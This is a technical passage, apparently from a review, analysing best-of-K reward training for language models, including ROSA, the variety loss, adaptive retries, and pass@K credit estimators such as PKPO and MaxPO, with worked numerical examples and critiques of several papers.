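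One example compares ROSA with diversity bonuses when there are three possible answers, where A and B are right and C is always wrong. An entropy bonus makes the best policy give C some probability. Another diversity bonus multiplies each answer's reward by the share of other answers in the set that differ from it. With this bonus, a sampler that splits evenly between A and C, and so is wrong half the time, gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. A sampler that gives A 95% of the time and C the rest gets less, at 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

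ROSA avoids this mistake, but the claim that it ranks imperfect policies correctly by their rewards is too strong. Suppose there are four draws and two equally weighted reward functions, one that rewards only A and one that rewards only B. A sampler that always answers A scores 0.5. A sampler that draws A and B 40% of the time each and C the remaining 20% scores 1 − 0.6^4, or 0.87. The second sampler gets the higher ROSA score, although its average reward is lower and a fifth of its answers are wrong under both functions. Moving probability from C to A or B always raises the ROSA score, so the optimum contains no wrong answers, but a partly trained model can still raise its score by covering more answers while becoming less accurate.

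ROSA also needs more information than ordinary training. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it requires a distribution of reward functions, just as a diversity bonus requires a measure of difference. An entropy bonus needs neither. The designer's choice of reward functions and weights determines which kinds of variety the model learns.

In one experiment, a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, had to produce a sequence of integers. The first reward function gave +1 if every integer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every integer had the opposite parity. The second function reversed these rewards. The two functions average to zero for every answer, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, even with a diversity bonus. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of sequence and satisfied each function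 about half the time.

In a second toy experiment, six reward functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 each favoured a different curve, and the sampler drew eight answers at a time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the result as covering the curves in proportion to their weights. When all six curves are far apart, however, their formula gives shares of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.12 for weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best spread is somewhat flatter than proportional.

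The language model test used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH collection of competition problems. Four equally weighted reward functions each required a correct answer in a different length range, from under 400 characters to between 4,000 and 40,000. Ordinary training on the average reward produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA, with eight draws per problem, produced answers in all four ranges without lowering the overall pass@K. This is the most direct evidence here that a language model can learn to spread its answers over hidden preferences without losing accuracy.

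However, the preferences concerned only the length of correct answers. The reward functions did not reward different methods or better explanations, so the model could satisfy them without adding anything useful. Asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the trained model gave one correct solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeated the same calculation several times, with general remarks about complex numbers in between.

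GX-Chen and colleagues also used reward functions to represent eight judges, some of whom had the wrong answer, and found ROSA more robust than ordinary training. However, this experiment involved errors in the reward rather than differing preferences.

### The variety loss in trajectory prediction

Researchers who predict the movements of cars and pedestrians had encountered the same effect by 2019. A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and a model trained to minimize the average error of a single prediction may predict a path in between. To avoid this, several groups trained models to minimize the distance between the true path and the closest of K predictions. This "variety loss" is best-of-K scoring with the negative distance as the reward.

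*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) proves that, for large N, the best density of predictions under this loss is approximately proportional to the square root of the true density. A model trained this way therefore overstates how often unlikely things happen. If one stretch of road is nine times as likely to contain the car as another of the same length, it gets only three times as many predictions.

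Their proof is narrower than the theorem. It covers one dimension, and they extend it only to cases where the expected distance to the nearest of N predictions falls in proportion to 1/N. In d dimensions, that distance normally falls as N^(−1/d). With 100 times as many predictions, the nearest one is 100 times closer on a line but only ten times closer on a plane.

The same balancing argument as before gives the general rule. Let p be the true density and q the density of N predictions in d dimensions. If the error is the distance raised to the power s, the expected error at a point is proportional to (Nq)^(−s/d). Minimising its average over p makes q proportional to p^(d/(d+s)). Pronzato and Zhigljavsky cite the same exponent from Zador's theorem, a classical result about the best positions for a large number of points. The exponent is one half only when s equals d, as it does for ordinary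 distance on a line. For ordinary distance, it is two thirds on a plane and six sevenths for a path with six coordinates, where q is close to the true density.

The exponent does not depend on N once N is large, whereas the best shares for separate answers keep getting flatter as K grows. The difference comes from partial credit: when the score is based on distance, extra predictions in a likely region keep reducing the error there. With separate answers, only an exact match counts, so extra draws on an answer that is almost certainly in the set add nearly nothing.

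Thiede and Brahma's experiments support the square root in one dimension. With a bell curve as the true density and 256 predictions, the best exponent was 0.5. They also trained a small network on data with two peaks, using 128 predictions. Squaring the density it learned reduced its divergence from the true density from 0.128 to 0.019. The network learned well only when training started with few predictions and gradually increased the number.

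The reported best exponent in ten dimensions is close to 0.5 even for small N. This conflicts with the general rule, which gives 10/11 for large N, and with the pull towards the centre when there are few draws. A rough calculation for 256 predictions puts the nearest one about 2.2 units from a typical target if the predictions follow the true density, and about 2.5 units away if they follow its square root. The ten-dimensional result is therefore probably wrong.

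They also trained a model on recordings of highway traffic and looked for the power that best turned its predictions back into the true probabilities. For the first three time steps together, the best power was 2.00, as the square root implies. Those paths have six coordinates, for which the general rule gives a power of 7/6, so the match supports the theorem only if the paths vary mainly along one dimension, such as the car's speed. For Social-GAN, a pedestrian model trained partly on the variety loss, the best power was 2.50 for the first step and 1.63 for the second, and the correction failed from the third step on.

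Thiede and Brahma also object to using the variety loss to compare models, because it rewards a model for spreading its predictions more widely than the truth. The problem is worse when only one of the models was trained on that loss. They recommend also reporting the log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to what happened.

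## What changes when each attempt can see the earlier ones

In the 0.75 / 0.25 case, the best independent sampler scores 0.81 out of a possible 1 with two draws, because 62.5% of its pairs contain the same answer twice.

### Randomness in place of a plan

An independent sampler can't assign one answer to the first draw and the other to the second, because both draws come from the same distribution. If it never varied, it would give the more likely answer twice and score 0.75. Without coordination, the best it can do is randomize so that the draws differ some of the time.

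A sampler that receives the attempt number as input doesn't need randomness. It can give the most likely answer first, the next most likely second, and so on. If three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two attempts score 0.90 this way, compared with 0.70 for the best independent sampling.

Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, calculate how much speed searchers lose when they can't coordinate in a related problem, where several of them look for a treasure in an ordered list of places. If k searchers divide the list between them, they are k times as fast as one. Without communication, the best possible speed-up is (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², which is 9/8 for two searchers and about 4.5 for sixteen.

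### A safe attempt and a risky one

If feedback shows only that a guess was wrong, the next answer on the list is still the best one to try, so the whole list can be chosen without feedback. Feedback matters more when attempts can succeed to different degrees, because the result of one attempt then affects how much risk is worth taking on the next.

Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts and two actions. The safe action earns 0.5 but fails with a small probability γ, and the risky action earns 1 with probability 0.25. Failures earn nothing. A fixed plan chooses both actions in advance, while an adaptive plan can choose the second after seeing the first result.

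With γ = 0.1, the best fixed plan uses each action once. Its reward is 1 if the risky action succeeds and 0.5 if only the safe one does, so its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. The adaptive plan starts with the safe action. If that succeeds, a reward of 0.5 is already secured, and trying the risky action next raises the expected best reward to 0.625. If it fails, the plan repeats the safe action, for an expected reward of 0.45. The adaptive plan's overall expected reward is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075.

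| How the sampler chooses its two attempts | Best-of-2 score |
|---|---|
| Risky action twice | 0.438 |
| Safe action twice | 0.495 |
| Independent draws, safe with probability 0.62 | 0.530 |
| Fixed plan, one of each | 0.588 |
| Adaptive plan, safe action first | 0.608 |

For any small γ, the fixed plan scores 5/8 − 3γ/8 and the adaptive plan scores 5/8 − γ/8 − γ²/2. Poiani and colleagues give the last term as γ², which would make the adaptive plan's score 0.6025 at γ = 0.1, but this error doesn't affect their conclusion.

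In this example, coordination raises the score more than feedback does. Moving from independent draws to a fixed plan adds 0.057, and adapting the plan to earlier results adds another 0.02. The score of an adaptive plan also depends on the order of the actions. If the risky action comes first, the safe action is the right follow-up to a failure, and nothing can improve the score after a success. The first result therefore never changes the plan, and the score is 0.5875 again.

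### How much adapting can gain

Poiani and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which adapting raises the score by a factor that approaches at least 1.24 as K grows. The safe action earns 1/K with probability 1/K, and the risky action earns 0.5 with probability 1/K². The adaptive plan repeats the safe action until it succeeds once, then uses every remaining attempt on the risky action, because another safe success would add nothing. A fixed plan splits the attempts between the two actions in advance. For large K, the best split gives about 69% of them to the safe action and scores 0.65/K, compared with 0.82/K for the adaptive plan.

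The gap is smaller for small sets. By direct calculation, adapting gains 11% in this construction with four attempts and 22% with sixteen.

*Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) cites a theorem by Asadpour and Nazerzadeh that limits how much seeing earlier attempts can help. The theorem implies that, when each attempt is a single action, the best adaptive plan scores at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as much as the best fixed plan. But it requires the outcomes to be independent, as *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) explains, so that one attempt's result reveals nothing about another's.

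### Why two numbers are enough memory

Poiani and colleagues prove that an adaptive plan only has to remember the best return from a finished attempt and the running return of the current one, where return is the total reward over an attempt's steps. It also needs to know its current state, the step and the attempt number. This is enough because earlier attempts affect the final maximum only through their best return, and the steps already taken in the current attempt affect it only through the running return and the current state.

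The sampler's best choice depends on both its running return in the current attempt and the best return from earlier attempts. Suppose each attempt starts by earning 0 or 1 at random, and the sampler then chooses between a certain bonus of 0.2 and a one-in-four chance of a 0.6 bonus. On the last attempt, with a running return of 1 and a previous best of 0.2, the certain bonus is better because it gives 1.2, while the gamble gives 1.15 on average. If the previous best is already 1.2, the gamble is better because the certain bonus would only match it. The same is true if the previous best is 0.2 and the running return is 0.

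### The cost of planning and learning

Even with so little to remember, finding the exact best plan can be infeasible because the running return can take an enormous number of values. If every step offers a choice between 0 and a reward that halves at each step, twenty steps produce over a million possible totals. Poiani and colleagues show that a planner able to compare actions exactly could also solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Exact planning is therefore NP-hard, even with only two attempts, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

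If a small error is acceptable, the planner doesn't need to track every exact reward total, because nearly equal totals have nearly equal value. It can round each reward to a grid of width κ and work backwards from the last step of the last attempt. With H steps per attempt and rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting plan loses at most 2κH. For twenty steps and a grid of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 and the planner considers only about 20,000 totals.

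These results assume that the planner knows the probability of every outcome. If it has to learn these probabilities, it needs about K times as many samples as in ordinary reinforcement learning, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability about 1/K, but one's probability is higher by a small amount Δ. Using the worse action in all K attempts lowers the chance of at least one success by roughly KΔ, so the planner has to detect a difference of about ε/K to get within ε of the best score. This takes roughly the success rate divided by the square of the difference, or (1/K)/(ε/K)² = K/ε² samples.

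Poiani and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is small. It relies on a simulator that can start from any state, so a learner that has to reach each state by its own actions may need more samples.

### Refinement by language models

Many systems have a language model revise its work over several attempts. Poiani and colleagues see their result as support for keeping a short summary of earlier attempts rather than all of them. The result also suggests telling the model its best score so far. A model that already has a program passing six tests out of ten gains nothing from another that passes six, so it should try an unfamiliar algorithm even if that usually fails. If it has no working program yet, it may do better to try a reliable algorithm first.

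But the theory reduces each finished attempt to a score, and a failed attempt at a maths problem or a program is also evidence about the right answer. Suppose the target is a whole number from 1 to 15 and the sampler has four guesses. If each wrong guess gets the reply "higher" or "lower", halving the range each time always finds the number within four guesses. A fixed list of four guesses succeeds 27% of the time. Adapting raises the success rate by a factor of 3.75, well beyond the 1.58 limit, because the outcomes are no longer independent. Remembering only the best score so far doesn't help the sampler choose its next guess, since that score stays at zero until a guess is right. The sampler has to remember which numbers are still possible, and the equivalent for a language model may be the text of its earlier attempts.

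Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) make a similar simplification in *ReAPO* when they derive a training rule for retries. They assume that a failed attempt affects later ones only by having failed, an assumption they call "overly conservative". In their method, a model that answers wrongly sees its answer again with an instruction to try something else. Each attempt earns its own reward, so a successful retry doesn't reinforce the failure before it.

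During training, the share of retries that repeated the failed answer quickly fell to almost zero. The first attempts, which the model still drew independently, repeated one another about as often as under GRPO. The retries served mainly as a way to explore during training, and Dao and colleagues tested the finished models on first attempts alone. A four-billion-parameter model trained with retries averaged 31.0% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 28.8% for GRPO. Retries use extra computation, but on a smaller model the method also beat GRPO when GRPO was given twice as many samples per problem.

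In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to succeed within K attempts. In one task, the model must find a shortest path through a network without knowing which of two states near the end, chosen at random, is a trap. With two attempts, success levelled off at around 75% before rising further. Two independent random guesses would succeed 75% of the time, whereas switching states after hitting the trap would always succeed. The plateau suggests that the model learned to guess at random before it learned to coordinate its guesses.

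Their proof that their main training method optimises the right objective assumes that an attempt depends on how many attempts came before it, but not on what they contained. Such a fixed plan is enough for the trap task, where the model can always try one state first and the other second, but not for the number game.

### Writing the whole set in one output

A model can also coordinate its attempts without feedback by writing them all in a single output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reason once and then list three answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list, and a list with duplicates earns nothing. If a question has only one correct answer, this is the same as scoring the best of three.

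On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 62% for three independent samples from a model trained on single answers. The list also used 43% fewer tokens, because the model didn't repeat its reasoning. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. On short programming tasks, the average number of correct programs out of three rose from 0.98 to 1.35, and the accuracy of a single program rose from 29% to 49%.

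Puri and colleagues count programs as different if their syntax differs, and by this measure nearly all the lists contained three different programs. In the example they print, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in how they store intermediate results. Their results on trivia questions with missing context are hard to interpret, because they report a score for three independent samples (0.17) that is lower than the accuracy of a single sample (0.19).

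A ban on duplicates is a weak incentive for variety. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues argue in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) that writing answers together lets a model vary them but gives it little reason to. Their method, VPO, splits the reward into parts, such as citing the right paragraphs and giving the right final answer. It draws many random weightings of these parts, takes the score of the best of three jointly written answers under each weighting, and averages those scores. This objective is close to ROSA's, except that each answer can depend on the ones before it.

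The VPO experiments used questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue), chains of clues about unnamed entities (EUREQA), mazes with conflicting goals, and calls to software tools (ToolRL). The table gives the best score among 30 answers, using a fixed weighting of the score's parts. The jointly written answers came from ten outputs, each containing three answers.

| Training | MuSiQue | EUREQA | Maze | ToolRL |
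|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single answers | 0.423 | 0.153 | 0.714 | 0.123 |
| GRPO, single answers | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.432 | 0.925 |
| Best-of-K, independent answers | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.577 | 0.954 |
| Joint answers, fixed weighting | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.436 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.593 | 0.952 |

Writing the answers jointly with a fixed weighting did worse than ordinary GRPO on two of the four tasks, which supports the argument about incentives. But that baseline follows Puri and colleagues, whose reward adds up the answers' scores instead of taking the best, so the comparison doesn't show whether a plain best-of-three score would have provided enough incentive. VPO's lead over best-of-K training with independent answers is also modest, and on ToolRL the two are practically equal.

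The maze results are less favourable than Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest. They highlight VPO as the best trained method, but the untrained model scored 0.714 with 30 answers, higher than any trained model. Training improved maze scores only for smaller sets. With three answers, VPO scored 0.512 and the untrained model scored 0.341.

VPO also loses some single-answer accuracy. On a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO was better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

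In *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes up to five solution outlines together, then selects one and works it out in full, so the set produces only one answer. A bonus rewards outlines whose numerical representations are far apart, which encourages differences in content whether or not they make a correct solution more likely.

Writing the answers together in one output makes it harder to credit each one individually. VPO applies a single advantage to the whole output, so when one good answer gives the set a high score, training also makes any poor answers in the set more likely.

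## Turning a best-of-K score into credit for each candidate

A policy-gradient step needs a multiplier for every candidate, but best-of-K scoring produces only one number per set. When the K candidates are drawn separately, there are several ways to divide that number among them. These methods give the same gradient on average and differ mainly in how noisy the training is.

### Misses that share in a success

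The simplest method gives every member of a set the set's score. Programs A to D would all get 1.0, because D passes every test. Suppose the best program in a second set of four passes six tests, so that set scores 0.6. Subtracting the average of the two scores gives each program in the first set an advantage of +0.2 and each program in the second an advantage of −0.2. Training then makes program A more likely, even though it failed nine tests, and makes the program that passed six less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "hitchhiking".

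Hitchhiking averages out over many sets. With rewards of 0 or 1, a right answer always gets 1, while a wrong answer gets 1 only if another member of its set is right. If each draw is right 20% of the time and K = 8, a wrong answer gets 0.79 on average, which is still 0.21 less than a right answer. The average step is exactly the gradient of the best-of-K score, so the method has the correct target and the harm comes from noise.

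To measure the noise, suppose training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of a right answer. The table shows the average step for K = 8 and the standard deviation of a step estimated from one set. It compares the simple method, the same method with the expected set score subtracted, and the marginal contribution, which credits a candidate only with what it adds to the maximum.

| Chance that a draw is right | Average step | Noise, shared score | Noise, shared score minus its average | Noise, marginal contribution |
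|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

At 50%, the simple method's noise is almost 90 times the average step. Nearly every set contains a right answer, so nearly every wrong answer gets full credit. Tang and colleagues calculate that this method's variance grows in proportion to K, whereas the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K when each candidate earns its own reward.

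In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the simple method did worse as K rose from 2 to 4 to 8. It had two disadvantages besides hitchhiking. They subtracted no baseline, and their 16 answers per prompt made only two separate sets of eight.

### How hard to push on each prompt

With rewards of 0 or 1, the exact gradient follows from the slope of pass@K given earlier. If p is the chance that a draw is right, then

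∇ pass@K = K(1 − p)^(K−1) × ∇p.

Here ∇p is the gradient of pass@1, which ordinary training follows. The factor (1 − p)^(K−1) is the chance that the other K − 1 draws all fail, which is the only case where a right answer on the remaining draw helps. The table gives the weight K(1 − p)^(K−1).

| K | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
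| 4 | 3.88 | 2.92 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 7.46 | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| 16 | 13.76 | 3.29 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |

Best-of-8 training pushes more strongly than ordinary training on prompts the model solves less than 26% of the time, and more weakly on the rest. The threshold is 50% for K = 2 and 17% for K = 16.

The weight is a positive number that multiplies the whole pass@1 gradient. On a single prompt with binary rewards, the best-of-K gradient therefore points in the same direction as the ordinary one and differs only in size. Best-of-K training does not favour unusual right answers over common ones or encourage any particular wrong answer.

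The direction can change when many prompts share parameters. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) writes the pass@K gradient as an average, with these weights, of the prompts' pass@1 gradients, and proves that a step can raise pass@K while lowering pass@1. Suppose a small change to the model raises p from 0.01 to 0.011 on a hard prompt and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.49 on an easier one. Average pass@1 falls by 0.0045, but average pass@8 rises by 0.0034, because the same small change in p counts about 120 times as much on the hard prompt as on the easier one.

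### Three ways to credit four answers

In practice the trainer doesn't know p and has to estimate the gradient from a batch of n answers to the prompt, where n is usually larger than K. The estimators are easiest to compare using three averages for each candidate i:

- u_i is the average score of all sets of K answers in the batch that contain candidate i.
- w_i is the average score of all sets of K − 1 answers that leave it out.
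- v_i is the average score of all sets of K answers that leave it out.

The estimators then use u_i, u_i − w_i or u_i − v_i as the credit, apart from a constant factor of K/n.

In a batch of four answers, two right and two wrong, with K = 2, a right answer belongs to three pairs, which all score 1, so its u is 1. A wrong answer also belongs to three pairs, but only two of them contain a right answer, so its u is 2/3. This is the first estimator in Walder and Karkhanis's method, PKPO (Pass@K Policy Optimization). It averages over every possible set, so credit doesn't depend on how the trainer divides the batch, but wrong answers still get credit when they are grouped with right ones.

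The second kind of credit is the expected improvement, u_i − w_i. With K = 2, w_i is the average reward of the other three answers. For a right answer, u_i is 1 and w_i is 1/3, so the credit is 2/3. For a wrong answer, both are 2/3, so the credit is zero. Walder and Karkhanis used this version in their language-model experiments. When n = K, it reduces to the marginal contribution that Tang and colleagues use.

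Zhang and colleagues' method, RSPO, derives the same credits differently. It starts from the weight K(1 − p)^(K−1) and estimates (1 − p)^(K−1) as the share of sets of K − 1 other answers that contain only wrong answers. For a right answer in this batch, two of the three other answers are wrong, so the estimate is again 2/3. Using the whole batch's failure rate instead would give 1/2, but that method is biased because it includes the right answer when estimating how often the others fail.

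The third credit is u_i − v_i, which Takashiro and colleagues use in their method, MaxPO. Removing a right answer leaves one right and two wrong answers. Two of the three pairs among these score 1, so the right answer gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If a wrong answer is removed, every remaining pair contains a right answer, so the wrong answer gets 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The credits sum to zero in every batch, which Takashiro and colleagues call "centred".

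| Credit (right answer / wrong answer) | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set score, u_i | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2/3 | 1 / 1 |
| Expected improvement, u_i − w_i | 1 / 0 | 2/3 / 0 | 1/3 / 0 |
| Centred, u_i − v_i | 2/3 / −2/3 | 1/3 / −1/3 | 0 / 0 |

A miss therefore loses 2/3 under ordinary centred training, 1/3 when K = 2, and nothing at any K under expected improvement. With K = 3, the centred credits are all zero because every set of three contains a right answer.

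Despite these differences, all three estimators give the correct gradient on average, because w_i and v_i are baselines that don't depend on candidate i. Over many batches, w_i averages pass@(K−1) and v_i averages pass@K, whether candidate i is right or wrong. Averaged over the possible other answers, a right answer's credit exceeds a wrong answer's by (1 − p)^(K−1) under all three estimators. The gap differs within this one batch only because the answers that remain after removing a right answer are different from those that remain after removing a wrong one.

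The sign of a miss's credit is therefore a poor guide to whether training encourages exploration. Walder and Karkhanis say that their first estimator gives wrong answers some reward "to encourage exploration". But expected improvement removes that reward and has the same average gradient, so the reward can't be what makes the model explore.

### When a good answer loses credit

With graded rewards, best-of-K scoring can change the direction of training even on a single prompt. The table shows the centred credits for programs A to D.

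| Program | Tests passed | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| B | 3 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| C | 6 | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| D | 10 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.40 |

Ordinary training makes program C more likely, because C scores above the average of the other three. Training with K = 2 makes it slightly less likely. With K = 3, C gets the same negative credit as program A, because neither is ever the best in a set with D, and the only set of three without D contains both A and C. Binary rewards can't produce this change of sign, since all right answers get the same reward and so do all wrong ones.

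The centred credits need at least K + 1 answers, so four programs are not enough for K = 4. For that case, Tang and colleagues tried a simpler method, subtracting the mean marginal contribution from each program's own. The contributions here are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, so A, B and C each get −0.1 and D gets +0.3. Tang and colleagues note that this biases the gradient, because the new objective gives the best reward a weight of 3/4 and the second best a weight of 1/4.

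The bias is mild. That weighted sum is the average best score over the sets of three formed by leaving out each program in turn, so its expected value is the best-of-3 score. The credits are also three quarters of the values in the K = 3 column above. Subtracting the mean therefore trains the model for the best of K − 1 answers instead of the best of K. This makes little difference for K = 16, but for K = 2 it would be ordinary training.

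### Does centring reduce the noise?

Takashiro and colleagues argue that expected improvement leaves avoidable noise in the gradient because its credits are never negative. Each answer in the batch gets an upward push or none, so training can favor one answer over another only by pushing it up more strongly. Zhang and colleagues see the lack of negative credits as an advantage, arguing that training can become unstable when it keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already unlikely.

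The evidence on stability is mixed. Walder and Karkhanis report that their ordinary K = 1 training, with rewards of 0 or 1, diverged unless they subtracted the average reward of the other answers. Their training with larger K and uncentred expected improvement did not diverge, although the uncentred rewards are never negative in either case.

The average squared credit is a rough measure of noise, since it ignores how the answers' effects on the model overlap. With binary rewards and a large batch, it is p(1 − p)^(2K−2) for expected improvement and p(1 − p)^(2K−1) for the centred version. Centring therefore multiplies it by 1 − p for any K, a reduction of 90% on a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time and 10% on a prompt that it solves 10% of the time.

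In a small batch the baseline is noisy, and centring can make the credit estimates worse. The following values are for K = 2 and four answers.

| Credit | Average square, p = 0.1 | Average square, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average set score | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Expected improvement | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Centred | 0.10 | 0.13 |

This may help explain why the papers reached different conclusions. Walder and Karkhanis compared expected improvement with another baseline, which estimates the best-of-K score from the remaining answers, much as v_i does. Expected improvement was less noisy on their one-dimensional problem with the cliff, so they used it for language models.

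Takashiro and colleagues tested their version on bandit problems with 10 to 1,000 options and batches of eight. Centring helped more as the number of options grew, and it helped most at moderate values of K, because a large K leaves too few different sets from which to calculate the baseline. They also tested a shortcut that subtracts the average expected improvement of the other answers from each answer's own. The shortcut is biased because a good answer reduces the improvement the others can add, and so lowers its own baseline. Its error stayed roughly constant as they averaged over more batches, up to a million, while the errors of the two unbiased versions kept shrinking.

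They trained a language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with K = 2 and three random seeds. Measuring the gradient's variance directly would have taken a lot of compute, so they estimated it from running averages the optimizer already keeps. By the end of training, this estimate was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO, though their introduction describes 77.4% as the average reduction over the whole of training.

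That reduction is larger than the factor 1 − p would suggest, unless most of the noise came from prompts the model already solved about three quarters of the time. The two runs had also produced different models by then, so the formula may not explain the whole difference. Still, the estimate was lower throughout training, and centring takes little compute. MaxPO needs about n² operations per prompt and PKPO about n log n, both trivial for a few dozen answers compared with generating them.

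### Separate sets, reshuffled sets and all sets

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) also reached the centred credits, but by improving the simple method step by step. They began with "full sampling", in which they divided the answers to a prompt into separate sets of K, scored each set by its best answer, and normalised the scores with GRPO's formula. Every answer then received its set's advantage, even if it added nothing to the set's score.

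Separate sets use the answers inefficiently, because 32 answers make only eight sets of four. In the second variant, "bootstrap sampling", the trainer draws as many random sets as there are answers, and each answer receives the sum of the advantages of the sets that contain it. With 32 answers, this worked better than full sampling with 32 and about as well as full sampling with 128, which takes four times as much generation.

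The third variant replaces the random sets with a formula for the average over all possible sets. If R is the share of all sets of K that contain a right answer, and M is the share of the sets containing a given wrong answer in which all the other members are wrong too, the advantages are

right answer: (1 − R)/√(R(1 − R)); wrong answer: (1 − R − M)/√(R(1 − R)).

For two right and two wrong answers with K = 2, R is 5/6 and M is 1/3, so the advantages are +0.45 and −0.45, which are the centred credits of ±1/3 multiplied by a constant. Takashiro and colleagues prove the general result that, for any given n and K, the analytic method and MaxPO differ only by a fixed factor before division by the standard deviation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, bootstrap training lost some of its pass@K performance around step 400, while the analytic version kept improving.

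A larger K also makes the advantages smaller, so the model learned more slowly with K = 8 than with K = 4. Chen and colleagues fixed this by quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The model then learned faster with K = 8 than it had with K = 4.

They also checked whether the benefit came from rewarding wrong answers, as hitchhiking does. In ordinary training, they changed the reward of 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong answers from 0 to 1. Both pass@1 and pass@K fell, and they fell further as more rewards were flipped. This fits the explanation of hitchhiking as noise. Even if half the wrong answers earn 1, right answers still earn more on average. But flipped rewards also create a signal on prompts where every answer is wrong, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it. Best-of-K scoring gives no credit on those prompts.

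The formula also shows which prompts influence training most. Chen and colleagues add up the absolute advantages of all answers to a prompt and report that, with 32 answers, the total peaks when 50% are right for ordinary training and when 25% are right for K = 8. The 50% figure is correct, but their formula puts the K = 8 peak at four right answers out of 32, or 12.5%. It gives 25% for K = 4.

### Answers from an older version of the model

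All these estimators assume that the answers come from the current model. But generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several training steps on the same batch. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model.

The usual correction multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. For a set of K answers, the correction is the product of all K ratios, which can quickly become large. If each of eight answers has become 10% more likely, the set's correction factor is 1.1^8, or about 2.14.

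Bagirov and colleagues derived the best-of-K gradient with this correction. They then assumed that every ratio is close to 1 and replaced the product with 1 plus the sum of the individual changes. For eight answers that are each 1% more likely, the approximation gives 1.08, which is almost exact. For 10% it gives 1.8 instead of 2.14, and for 20% it gives 2.6 instead of 4.3. Unlike the original product, the approximation gives a biased gradient, though it should be close when each step is small.

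A program can compute the exact sum over all sets in time polynomial in the number of answers, although they justify the approximation by saying that this is exponentially hard. The program sorts the answers by reward and adds them one at a time, keeping a running total of the products for each set size. With the eight answers per prompt that they used, there are at most 70 sets of any given size. The approximation may still be worthwhile, because products of many ratios are noisy. In their coding experiments, where they took three rounds of updates on each batch, it beat the uncorrected versions on most of the best-of-128 comparisons.

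### Changing the advantages changes the reward

Some of these methods derive the advantages from the best-of-K score, while others change GRPO's advantages directly. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the two approaches are equivalent for binary rewards and large batches. In that setting, every rule that sets the advantages from the share of right answers amounts to maximising some function F(p), where p is the chance of success.

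The argument depends on the fact that right and wrong answers pull along the same line. On average, the direction that makes right answers more likely is ∇p/p, and the direction that makes wrong answers more likely is −∇p/(1 − p). Suppose a method gives the right answers a total weight of a(p) and the wrong answers a total weight of −b(p). The average step is then

[a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p)] × ∇p,

which is the gradient of a function F whose slope is the expression in brackets. For GRPO, both weights are √(p(1 − p)), so the slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)) and F(p) is 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the standard deviation, which looks like a technical adjustment, thus changes the objective from the average success rate to the average of this function. For Chen and colleagues' analytic method, F is (2/K) arcsin √(pass@K).

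The slope of F is the weight a method puts on a prompt. The table compares this weight for four methods. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate can cancel any overall factor.

| Chance of success p | Average reward | GRPO | Exact best-of-8 | Chen and colleagues, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 7.46 | 3.49 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
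| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 | 0.001 |

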